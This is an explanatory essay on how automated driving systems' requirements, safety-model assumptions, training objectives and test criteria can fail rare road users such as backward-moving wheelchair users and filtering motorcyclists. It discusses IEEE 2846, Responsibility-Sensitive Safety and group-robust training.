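# Ensuring AI specifications represent small groups with unusual behaviour: lessons from self-driving cars

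## Who the small groups are and how a driving system is specified

An automated driving system is the software, sensors and computers that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a human driver. Its specification is everything that defines what the system should do: the requirements its developers write, the recordings of traffic they train it on and the tests each version must pass. Most of this material reflects modal behaviour, the most common way of behaving on the road, because that behaviour occurs most often. A small group is a set of people whom the system affects but who are rare in its data, and who look or move differently from the majority. Wheelchair users are one example, and motorcyclists who ride between lanes of slow cars are another.

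In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) described one such person, Adam, a friend with cerebral palsy who gets around the city by pushing his wheelchair backwards with his feet, craning his neck to see where he is going. He is faster than most pedestrians, and his path is uneven and can look erratic. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may doubt his competence or sobriety, turn his chair round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Cerebral palsy also affects his speech, so he cannot easily correct the stranger. Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, thought machines were unlikely to understand Adam any better, and warned that automated vehicles would amplify the misunderstanding if their training ignored people like him. This was a prediction, and the article includes no test of a vehicle or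 a model.

The test is known from later accounts. In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop of the web standards body W3C during the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus dated it to 2015. The models guided automated vehicles through intersections, and Treviranus tested how they would respond to a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model directed the vehicle to proceed, which would have run her over. The developers asked Treviranus to come back after the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. On the retest, the models gave the same result "with greater confidence", because the new data had strengthened the expectation that people in wheelchairs move forward.

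This is a thin record of an experiment. Treviranus named no developer or model and gave no number of trials or scores. The 2017 article came out two years after the test but doesn't mention it, and Adam is a man while the friend in the talk is a woman. (Treviranus may have changed details for privacy, or may know two people who travel this way.) Two texts from 2019 do not resolve these doubts. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-authored, relays a workshop participant's description of the friend but mentions no test. Funktionsrätt Sverige's *AI som inte diskriminerar* (2019), the notice for a Swedish lecture by Treviranus, describes Treviranus realising during a self-driving project that the plans would get a friend run over.

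Other people described the test with more certainty over time. Moura (2022) wrote *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), an American civil rights organisation. The brief introduced the test as "anecdotal evidence" and cited a 2018 blog post by Treviranus. Moura's version has a single model, which also failed to recognise the friend as a person, a detail that is not in the talk. DREDF's testimony to Congress in March 2023, in the passage quoted in Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023), presented the test simply as an example. A literature review by the American Foundation for the Blind described it as "one experiment" in which a simulated vehicle "consistently collided" with the woman.

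The same thing happened to a related claim. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, wrote that if training data lack people on scooters or in wheelchairs, a system will probably not recognise them as pedestrians. Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026), in *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, cite that report when they state that studies have found such failures to be frequent.

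The documented evidence consists of a person who moves this way and one expert's recollection that, on two occasions, several models would have driven into such a person. This is enough to justify testing for the failure, but it doesn't show how often a vehicle on the road today would fail this way.

Treviranus's explanation of the retest is still plausible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model estimates the chance that the next wheelchair user will travel backwards, and every wheelchair user in its data went forwards. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, puts the chance at 1/(n + 2) after n observations. That is about 8% after 10 wheelchair users and about 0.1% after 1,000. The model becomes more confident even though none of the new data concerns anyone like Adam. Real driving models are far more complicated, but the effect is in the same direction.

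### Perception, prediction and planning

Most driving systems work in stages. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and an object class such as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or other. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, often using its class, since cyclists and pedestrians tend to move differently. Planning chooses a path for the vehicle that avoids the forecast positions.

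Errors at one stage of the chain carry over to later stages. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to an account quoted by Whittaker and colleagues, it classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept switching until it ended on "bicycle". Each label requires a different forecast of how she would move.

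The two versions of the backward wheelchair also differ in which stage fails. In Moura's version, the system did not recognise a person, which is a failure of perception. In the talk, the models had encountered many wheelchairs and predicted that this one would roll the other way, which is a failure of prediction. Better detection would fix the failure in Moura's version but not the one in the talk.

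Some researchers now use a single general-purpose model for more stages of the chain. In a 2026 conference paper that appears in Civic and Responsible AI's *Robots, safety, and bias*, Yoldas and colleagues found that vehicles controlled by language models can inherit human drivers' biases in yielding to pedestrians. Merging the stages also gives engineers fewer places to write down or check what the system predicts a wheelchair user will do.

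### Four places where a specification lives

Four things define the intended behaviour of a system that learns: the written requirements (the document engineers often mean by "specification"), the developers' assumptions about other people, the training objective and the pass marks of the tests.

Hussain, Caritey and colleagues drew up written requirements for driverless urban shuttles and delivery robots in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*. They began with a concept of operation, then sorted the requirements by whether they concern the AI component, the vehicle or the wider mobility system, and started on requirements for tests. Written requirements also set the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should work. Requirements can leave out a group simply through how they define a term. For example, a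 rule that the vehicle must detect pedestrians at 60 metres leaves open whether a man on a mobility scooter is a pedestrian. Unless someone settles this in writing, whoever labels the training images will decide.

Assumptions about other road users may never be written into the specification. According to Whittaker and colleagues, American federal investigators found that Uber's system failed to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. Someone had either assumed that people cross at crosswalks or not considered the question. The people who make such assumptions can also overlook some groups. Ibrahimi and colleagues tracked the gaze of 1,272 people in an online experiment about autonomous vehicles and found that they consistently overlooked people with reduced mobility, compared with other demographic categories, even though they broadly endorsed fairness and diversity. A laboratory experiment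 with data science experts supported the result. The study measured human attention and did not test vehicles, but it is relevant because data scientists help decide what a training set contains.

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, usually an average error over all the examples. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) describes how training pushes a model towards a simplified picture of its data, more accurate for common features than for uncommon ones, and how a person can get unreliable results even when the training set included their data. The document is mainly about AI tools that help to make decisions about people, but the same statistics apply to cars. It supports a voluntary Canadian standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), whose technical committee Treviranus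 chaired. Engineers can also lose a group before training starts, when they remove records that look like noise.

The last part of the specification is the pass marks, or acceptance criteria, that a software version must meet before its developer may release it. A single overall score can hide failures on small groups. If 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all 20 but finds everyone else scores 99.8%. The choice of test cases matters as much as the score. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that purely data-driven methods cover only events that have already happened. They first drew on a database of 588 crash reports, but their sample clustered around a few causes, so they had to add cases from news headlines and personal experience to cover rarer ones.

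The four can disagree. A requirement can name wheelchair users while the training objective gives them almost no weight and no test has a pass mark for them. The requirement then has little effect on how the system behaves.

### Three kinds of rarity

Whittaker and colleagues cite a figure of one billion disabled people, or 15% of the world's population, but each particular combination of appearance and movement is rare. Treviranus pictures human needs as a starburst, with about 80% of them crowded into the middle fifth of the space and the rest scattered increasingly far apart. Engineers use the term "long tail" for many kinds of case that are each rare but together common.

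Saffary and colleagues write that edge cases often arise from an unusual variation in an otherwise typical scene. For small groups, it helps to ask which part of the scene is unusual.

A small group may be unusual only in appearance. A person on a mobility scooter often keeps to the pavement at a pedestrian's pace, and only the outline is unfamiliar to a detector trained on images of people on foot. Adding more images of scooters to the training data is a sensible remedy.

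What is unusual about a group may be how it moves. A detector may label a motorcycle correctly every time because it is a familiar object. But a motorcyclist who filters, riding between lanes of stopped or slow traffic, takes a path that few other vehicles take, through a gap that a planner may treat as free space when changing lanes. Recordings of filtering might help with this, though more photographs of motorcycles will not. Adam's case also involves unusual movement, so extra data on ordinary wheelchair users could make the models in the talk more confident without making them more accurate.

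Sometimes only the setting is unusual. For example, a wheelchair user may travel along the edge of the road because a parked van blocks the pavement. The wheelchair looks and moves like any other, but software designed on the assumption that people use the pavement may forecast that the user will leave the road at any moment.

One person can be unusual in more than one of these ways. Herzberg was on foot, but the bicycle changed her outline and she was away from a crosswalk. Such combinations are much rarer in data than either trait alone. If one pedestrian in 100 has an unusual outline and one in 1,000 is in an unusual place, and the two are unrelated, only one in 100,000 is unusual in both ways.

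None of this requires a car to work out who is disabled. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020), the report of a workshop of 20 people from British universities, industry and government, asked whether vehicles should detect the characteristics that equality law protects. It favours predicting a person's trajectory accurately and testing across diverse scenarios. This approach also covers motorcyclists, whom equality law does not protect as such. Testers still need data that labels disabled people, however. Moura argues that nobody can find a gap in performance for disabled people unless the dataset identifies them accurately, and this seems right.

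### What counts as legitimate

Behaviour is legitimate if it is lawful where it happens or if a person needs it to get about. A purely legal test would exclude a wheelchair user in the road wherever the rules require pedestrians to use the pavement, even when it is blocked. A test based only on need would also be too narrow, because motorcyclists who filter through traffic where the law permits it could wait in the queue with the cars.

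Merely illegal behaviour, such as crossing against a red light, breaks a rule without any wish to interfere with the vehicle. Hostile behaviour is aimed at the vehicle, as when someone steps out to trap it for fun. A driving system has to avoid hitting all of these people. Beyond that, a developer may reasonably try to discourage the prankster, and may treat the person crossing on red as a hazard to plan for. Adam has a stronger claim, because the vehicle should expect him and give him enough room to cross without having to change how he moves.

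Saffary and colleagues use "adversarial" for any element that may contribute to a failure, such as a bicycle that falls off the car in front. Their use of the word doesn't imply malice, so a list of adversarial cases is a poor guide to whose behaviour a system may discourage. People can also mistake legitimate behaviour for an error, as the strangers who turn Adam's chair round do. Karen Nakamura, a disability scholar whom Whittaker and colleagues quote, warned that the people who train vision systems may misrecognise wheelchair users in much the same way.

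The law also differs from place to place. California allows motorcyclists to ride between lanes of moving traffic, but many other American states forbid it. Pedestrians may cross most British roads away from a marked crossing, but can be fined for doing so elsewhere. A developer therefore cannot use the same list of legitimate behaviours in every city. A system trained where riding between lanes is illegal will also have seen little of it before it is used somewhere that motorcyclists do it every day.

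## Writing down what other road users may do

Developers who know which behaviour is lawful in a city still have to decide what limits to assume, such as how fast someone may cross the road, how hard the car in front may brake and how sharply a cyclist may swerve. They need these limits because a car that allowed for every physically possible move could not drive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway. Any of them could swerve into it, leaving it no way to escape, and it could rule this out only by staying parked.

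Pedestrians cause the same difficulty on city streets. Mobileye, where the three worked, considered a car passing a row of parked vehicles when someone might sprint out from behind them at the highest speed a human can reach. Even if the car left 5 m between itself and the parked vehicles, it would have to stay below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues reproduced this result in their own model in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023).

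Every system that makes progress therefore assumes that other people stay within certain limits.

### Scenarios, road users and limits

IEEE, an international engineering association, published a technical standard in 2022 that deals only with these assumptions, the *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846). It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In slides from January 2022, shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defined this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

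The working group started with a set of common driving situations. For each situation and each type of road user, it listed the properties that govern movement, such as speed and acceleration, and kept those that affect safety. Each of these became an assumption in the form of an inequality, for example that a pedestrian's speed is at most some maximum. The slides give these scenarios and sample limits:

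| Scenario | What the assumptions limit |
|---|---|
| The car follows another road user | Hardest braking |
| The car drives next to another road user | Sideways speed and acceleration, reaction time |
| The car drives between two road users | The follower's acceleration, weakest braking and reaction time |
| A vulnerable road user crosses in front | Speed, rate of turning, reaction time |
| Another road user approaches head-on | Acceleration, weakest braking, sideways drift |
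| Intersection with everyone in view | Hardest and weakest braking, rate of turning, reaction time |
| Intersection with someone hidden | Hardest braking, acceleration, rate of turning |

A maximum speed covers Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards along an uneven path, as long as the software applies it in every direction. But a maximum rate of turning may not cover him if developers base it on people who walk in straight lines.

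The slides divide road users into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and "other VRUs" (vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle body around them). They do not mention motorcycles, scooters or wheelchairs. A motorcycle could count as a vehicle or an "other VRU", and a powered wheelchair as an "other VRU" or a pedestrian. The choice affects which limit applies. Other lists are more specific. *Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2020), by 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, has separate entries for motorcyclists, wheelchair users, and people on scooters, skateboards and Segways. A technical report on transport systems by ISO (2023), the international standards body, lists e-scooters, power wheelchairs and motorcycles.

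An amendment, IEEE 2846a, may fill part of this gap. According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was already on sale and the formal version was due that summer. IEEE says the amendment adds lane-change scenarios and "additional types of road users", which it does not name. An earlier IEEE project description also mentions merging lanes and guidance on combining simple scenarios into complex ones. The lane-change scenarios are relevant to motorcyclists who ride between lanes only if developers include a motorcycle in them.

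### Who chooses the numbers

The slides give the maximums as symbols without values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

Regulators had settled very little when the standard came out. The IEEE slides list only two precedents. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation allows a system to assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Neither concerns people outside vehicles. The European Union's 2022 approval rules include pedestrians moving at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) in their collision tests. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. A system could pass those tests while assuming nobody on foot or in a wheelchair ever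 exceeds 1.4 m/s.

This leaves most of the choice to manufacturers. In April 2025 they got some guidance from IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321). Its public summary describes a procedure but gives no values. Developers identify which assumptions apply in a given context and which values are reasonably foreseeable there. They update the assumptions as the scene unfolds, then check their choices by comparing the safety model's output with performance objectives. This check could expose an assumed top speed that is too low for wheelchair users if one objective is to avoid hitting them, but it would favour the low value if the main objective is smooth traffic.

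*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 also has no procedure for assessing conformity and does not prescribe how the vehicle should behave. A developer can follow the standard whether they assume a maximum pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s or 5 m/s.

Published measurements support a wide range of speeds. The IEEE slides give average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at intersections, and maximums of 4.0 m/s for jogging in a laboratory and 12.4 m/s for running. These figures come from a review of 30 technical documents. The review summarised values for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and listed other vulnerable road users as a gap in the literature.

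Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to fill in the limits using almost three hours of drone video of traffic on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They took the highest value in each scenario as the limit. The recordings cover 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users. They have classes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists but none for wheelchair users, so annotators must have labelled any wheelchair users as something else or left them out.

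The results for the smaller classes were strange. When the car drives next to someone, there were 4,416 cases with pedestrians but only 73 with cyclists and 92 with motorcyclists. The maximum sideways speed came out at 0.0 m/s for both cyclists and motorcyclists. This is hard to believe, because the cyclists drifted sideways by up to 0.66 m. A system that used this value would assume that a motorcyclist alongside never moves sideways.

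Limits based on observed maximums can also be high. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s, which is a sprint. A limit at that speed would easily cover a powered wheelchair, but only because the data happened to include someone running. It would also make a car very cautious around everyone, so developers have a reason to choose a lower limit.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

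Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, turns limits like these into driving decisions. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The car keeps a safe distance from each road user, and when a distance becomes unsafe it must respond in a set way, usually by braking. For a car behind another car, the minimum safe distance is

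d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ is its reaction time, a is the most it may accelerate before it reacts, and b is the least it will brake afterwards. The speed of the car in front is u, and B is the hardest that it may brake. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers while reacting to its braking distance, then subtracts the braking distance of the car in front.

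Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 m. If it might brake at 16 m/s², the distance grows to 53 m. If there is no limit on how hard it might brake, the car behind has to treat it as already stationary and needs 65 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if the rear car responds properly and the assumptions hold, it never hits the car in front. If the car in front brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulation should set such values.

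For pedestrians, the model uses the same ideas with different parameters. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. The model limits how quickly they can change direction, and assumes that in an emergency they carry on in a straight line after the reaction time. On some roads with a sidewalk, cars have priority and do not have to allow for someone suddenly running into the road, although they must brake for a person who entered it at a safe distance. A wheelchair user who left the sidewalk to get round a parked van would have this protection once in the road, but the model would not have required the car to slow down beforehand.

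### A wheelchair at 3 m/s

An illustrative example shows how much one number can matter. A car 5 m long is travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h). It reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs about 27.6 m to stop: 6.5 m before braking and 21.1 m while braking. A person comes into view 6 m to the side of the car's path and heads straight towards the path. The car cannot steer around them.

If people move at no more than 1.5 m/s, this person needs at least 4 s to reach the car's path. The car can travel 52 m in that time, so its whole length can clear the crossing point if it starts up to 47 m away. It can stop in time if it is at least 27.6 m away. It therefore always has at least one safe option.

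A powered wheelchair moving at 3 m/s covers the 6 m in 2 s. The car travels 26 m in that time, so it clears the crossing point before the wheelchair arrives only if it starts within 21 m of that point. If it starts between 21 and 27.6 m away, it can neither clear the point in time nor stop before reaching it. For example, a car that starts 24 m away and keeps going is still passing the point when the wheelchair arrives. If it brakes instead, it is 2.5 m short of the point at that moment and still moving at 7 m/s.

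By then a more accurate assumption about wheelchair speeds would not help, though it would have helped earlier, when the car chose how fast to approach a place where someone might appear. At 10 m/s, the dangerous zone runs only from 15 to 17.5 m.

The result also depends on the car's brakes and reaction time. Graubohm and colleagues assumed emergency braking of 6.5 m/s², which they describe as the lower end of what ordinary cars can achieve. With that braking, a car travelling at 13 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s stops in 19.5 m, and the zone disappears. With the 1 s reaction time that they used, the zone runs from 21 to 26 m. Developers can therefore protect the wheelchair user with better brakes or faster reactions as well as lower speeds, but only if they know they have to plan for 3 m/s.

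### The cost of caution

Wider limits protect people who move unusually, but they also make a car brake for dangers that never materialise and hold up the traffic behind it. Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, makes the developers' case in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* by imagining a car that must never hit the vehicle in front. The car would always have to assume that this vehicle could brake like a race car, and would leave such long gaps that it worsened traffic and annoyed other drivers. Weast preferred parameters that balance safety and usefulness and that developers can adjust to what each society expects.

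Graubohm and colleagues measured this cost in simulation. They calculated the highest speed at which a car could still stop for a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle:

v = √(t²b² + 2bs) − tb

where t is the reaction time, b is the braking and s is the distance to the possible collision point. This is the stopping calculation from the wheelchair example, solved for speed. The simulated car then drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, passing three parked recreational vehicles with only 0.325 m to spare. With no allowance for hidden people, the trip took 16.8 s. With moderate assumptions it took 29.1 s, and with extreme ones 76 s.

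The moderate assumptions included a pedestrian speed of 1.6 m/s, an ordinary walk. Most of the extra 12 seconds therefore come from protecting ordinary pedestrians, and protecting wheelchair users would add to that delay. The street was also a deliberately hard case. Larger gaps reduce the effect considerably, and roof-mounted sensors could see over smaller parked cars. But the simulation shows that developers can't simply choose the safest value for everything.

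Graubohm and colleagues also found a contradiction in how RSS handles hidden pedestrians. According to its documentation, assuming that someone may emerge from any hidden area is too defensive. But under RSS, a car avoids responsibility for hitting a pedestrian only if its average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. To meet this condition, the car may have to approach hidden areas at less than 10 km/h.

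One compromise is to set the limit at a percentile of observed behaviour, such as the speed that pedestrians stay below in 99% of crossings. However, the risk from excluding the remaining 1% may not be spread evenly across pedestrians. Someone who occasionally runs for a bus would exceed the limit on a few crossings a year, while someone in a fast powered wheelchair could exceed it on every crossing unless they slowed down to suit the car.

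This is a strong objection to using one percentile for all pedestrians, but it does not mean that every car must always allow for the fastest wheelchair. Developers could set a separate limit for wheelchair users and have cars slow down only where one is present or likely to appear. German law already varies its assumptions by person. Drivers may trust others to follow the rules, but Graubohm and colleagues note that this applies only to adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement.

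However, separate limits depend on the car recognising a wheelchair, and IEEE says that IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction. When the software keeps changing an object's label, as it did before the Uber crash in Arizona, Weast suggests that the safety model use a reasonable worst case that holds whatever the object turns out to be. This would protect a wheelchair user whose label keeps changing, but not one the software confidently mislabels as a pedestrian on foot. The software cannot label people hidden behind a van, so developers have to rely on what they know about the street. Outside a rehabilitation hospital, for example, they could use the wheelchair limit for anyone who might emerge.

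The definition in IEEE 2846 requires behaviour to have a "credible or measurable" rate of occurrence, so developers don't have to wait until enough fast wheelchairs appear in their recordings. They can rely on knowing that such wheelchairs exist and that people cross roads in them.

### Reasonable and unreasonable behaviour in tests

Assumptions about other road users can also determine whether a crash counts as a failure. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed rules for scoring driving systems automatically over large numbers of tests. If all other road users behave reasonably, a single collision fails the whole system. If someone behaves unreasonably, a collision gets a severity score, which testers combine with the results of many other tests. They reason that a car cannot avoid every crash caused by unreasonable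 behaviour, but can still reduce the risk.

The distinction makes sense for a driver who runs a red light. For the wheelchair user in the example, the result depends on the speed that developers or regulators set as the limit of reasonable behaviour. If the limit is 1.5 m/s, a collision with the user travelling at 3 m/s only adds to the severity score, but if it is 3 m/s, the same collision means the system does not pass. Myers and Saigol say that speed may affect whether a vehicle's behaviour is reasonable.

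The statistical part of the scheme puts rare groups at a further disadvantage. It compares harm with a tolerable rate per hour of driving, allowing for how often each type of scenario occurs. If a car meets a fast wheelchair on a collision course once in 100,000 hours and hits it one time in ten, there is one such collision per million hours. A regulator might accept that rate, even though the wheelchair user has a one in ten chance of being hit in each such encounter.

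Testers could instead treat all legitimate behaviour as reasonable, however rare. A lawful wheelchair speed would then always count as reasonable, while running a red light would not. But a car could not always meet a rule of no collisions, because a wheelchair user can emerge from behind a van too late for a car at normal speed to stop. Testers would have to decide how slowly the car should have approached the van before they could call the collision a failure. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make such decisions alone, because those decisions determine which collisions the public has to accept.

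## How training on averages underserves small groups

Written limits on how people may move bind only the parts of a driving system that engineers program directly. The rest of the system learns from data, usually by minimising an average error. For a dataset with m groups of people, the average error is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

where p is a group's share of the data and e is the error rate for that group.

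Suppose wheelchair users are 0.1% of the pedestrians in a dataset, and a detector misses 30% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The average miss rate is 0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 2%, or 2.028%. If engineers cut the miss rate for wheelchair users to 2%, the average would improve by 0.028 percentage points. Cutting the rate for everyone else from 2% to 1.9% instead would improve the average by about 0.1 points, more than three times as much.

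A manager who ranks projects by their effect on the average will choose the second. Training has the same bias because it adjusts the model after each batch of examples to reduce the average error. If each batch contained 256 pedestrians, more than three-quarters of the batches would include no wheelchair user. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in models that forecast movement, where minimising average error favours common, simple scenarios over rare, complex ones.

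The manager's choice has some merit. Among 10,000 pedestrians, 10 use wheelchairs, so closing the gap prevents about three misses, while the small improvement for the majority prevents about ten. If the two projects cost the same, the improvement for the majority protects more people. But it leaves each wheelchair user with more than 15 times the risk of anyone else at every crossing. The costs are also unlikely to be equal. A team that has worked on ordinary pedestrians for years may find another tenth of a point very expensive to gain, while the first few hundred images of wheelchairs could be cheap to collect.

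### Other ways to lose a group

Treviranus traces the removal of unusual records before training to statistical research, where analysts discard outliers to find dominant patterns. Driving researchers also remove unusual records, often for good reasons. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed vehicle trajectories with physically infeasible motion before analysing their simulations, because the motion was probably noise. A car that appears to jump sideways is almost certainly noise, but a similar filter for pedestrians, tuned on people who walk, might delete Adam's uneven backward path. Jeon and colleagues also excluded every scene with a traffic light, because their simulator could not handle traffic lights, and this removed anyone using those crossings from the data.

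Cleaning data can easily remove rare objects along with errors, because software has trouble telling them apart. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) ranked the vehicles in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo by rarity. The top of the list mixed wrong labels with real objects, such as oversized trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Someone has to look at such cases before deleting them.

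A self-driving car can also learn by copying human drivers. Waymo researchers trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The models learned to predict what the drivers and the people around them did next. Safety drivers are probably more careful than the public, but a model trained only to copy them is not trained to treat anyone better than they did. Adam faces the pavement he is leaving when he crosses a road. If drivers think he is moving away from the road and pull forward, a model trained on their recordings learns to do the same. It is unclear how often this happens, since Treviranus's account is about strangers on foot who misjudge Adam, not drivers.

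Human judgement also enters through scoring. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Waymo dataset of rare situations. Raters start each possible path for the car at 10 points. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or for "over-reactions to distant or irrelevant agents". A rater who thought Adam was leaving the road could take a point off a path in which the car waited for him.

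A group may also have too few examples for a model to learn how its members vary. Large neural networks can fit almost every training example, including those from rare groups, and still fail on new people from the same groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, but on new images its accuracy was 41.1% for the group it did worst on. A detector could likewise memorise 50 wheelchairs and still fail to recognise new ones.

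### Reweighting and oversampling

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the error on each example by a weight, usually one divided by the group's share of the data. In the example above, each wheelchair user would count 1,000 times and everyone else about once, so the two groups would have equal influence. The weighted average would start at 16%. Closing the gap would improve it by 14 points, while the small gain for the majority would improve it by only 0.05. Oversampling has a similar effect because it uses examples from the small group more often in training. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (2019) used balanced sampling to deal with extreme differences in how often the ten object classes appear in nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

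Both methods need a group label for each example, or a substitute for one. Repeating an example also adds no variety. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, tested oversampling on a model that forecasts the paths of road users, using high prediction error in place of a group label. On Waymo data, the error for the hardest 1% of cases fell from 4.81 to 4.30 m, but the overall error at the end of the forecast rose slightly, from 0.654 to 0.668 m. Park and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, because the model learned irrelevant details of the repeated scenes.

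New examples work better than repeated ones. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) added new examples using data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They sorted 2 million recordings into 23 types of scenario, picked two on which their model did badly, and added more recordings of those two while holding the total constant. For the rarer type, moving from a side road to a main road, increasing the number of recordings from 643 to 2,569 cut the error in the planned path by about a quarter. For the other, increasing it from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by a third. These scenarios were manoeuvres by the car rather than encounters with particular groups of people, but a company with a large fleet could collect a couple of thousand recordings of wheelchair users.

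### Minimising the worst group's error

Reweighting still minimises an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the error of whichever group does worst:

minimise over θ: max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) }

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the average loss in each group. Loss is a graded measure of error that training can reduce in small steps. If miss rates stand in for losses, the objective in the wheelchair example starts at 30%. Cutting the majority's miss rate to 1.9% doesn't change the objective, while closing the gap between the groups reduces it to 2%.

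Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from one group and raises that group's weight, by more when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. A group with high loss therefore gains influence until the model improves on it.

They compared this with ordinary training and with reweighting on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background is misleading, the hair-colour task, and judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new examples.

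| Task | Average: ordinary | Average: reweighted | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: reweighted | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentences | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO achieved the highest accuracy for the worst-performing group on every task, but it lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting did nearly as well on the bird task but slightly lowered the worst-performing group's accuracy on the sentence task.

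These gains depended on regularisation, which means stopping the model from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% for the worst group on hair colour. The model had already fitted every training example, so no group had enough loss left for group DRO to give it more weight. A strong penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's accuracy for the worst group to 86.7%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets, but needed more computing than ordinary training. It often changed very little when applied to a classifier that had already finished training, which is a problem for developers who would rather correct an existing detector than train a new one.

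Sagawa and colleagues worked with photographs and text, so the size of any benefit in driving is uncertain, but some problems are foreseeable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has many wrong labels, the method either overfits to those errors or fails to equalise the groups. A group can also have a high error rate because its cases are nearly impossible to get right. If "pedestrians mostly hidden behind vans" were one of the groups, it might always be the worst, and training would concentrate on it while performance on the other groups suffered.

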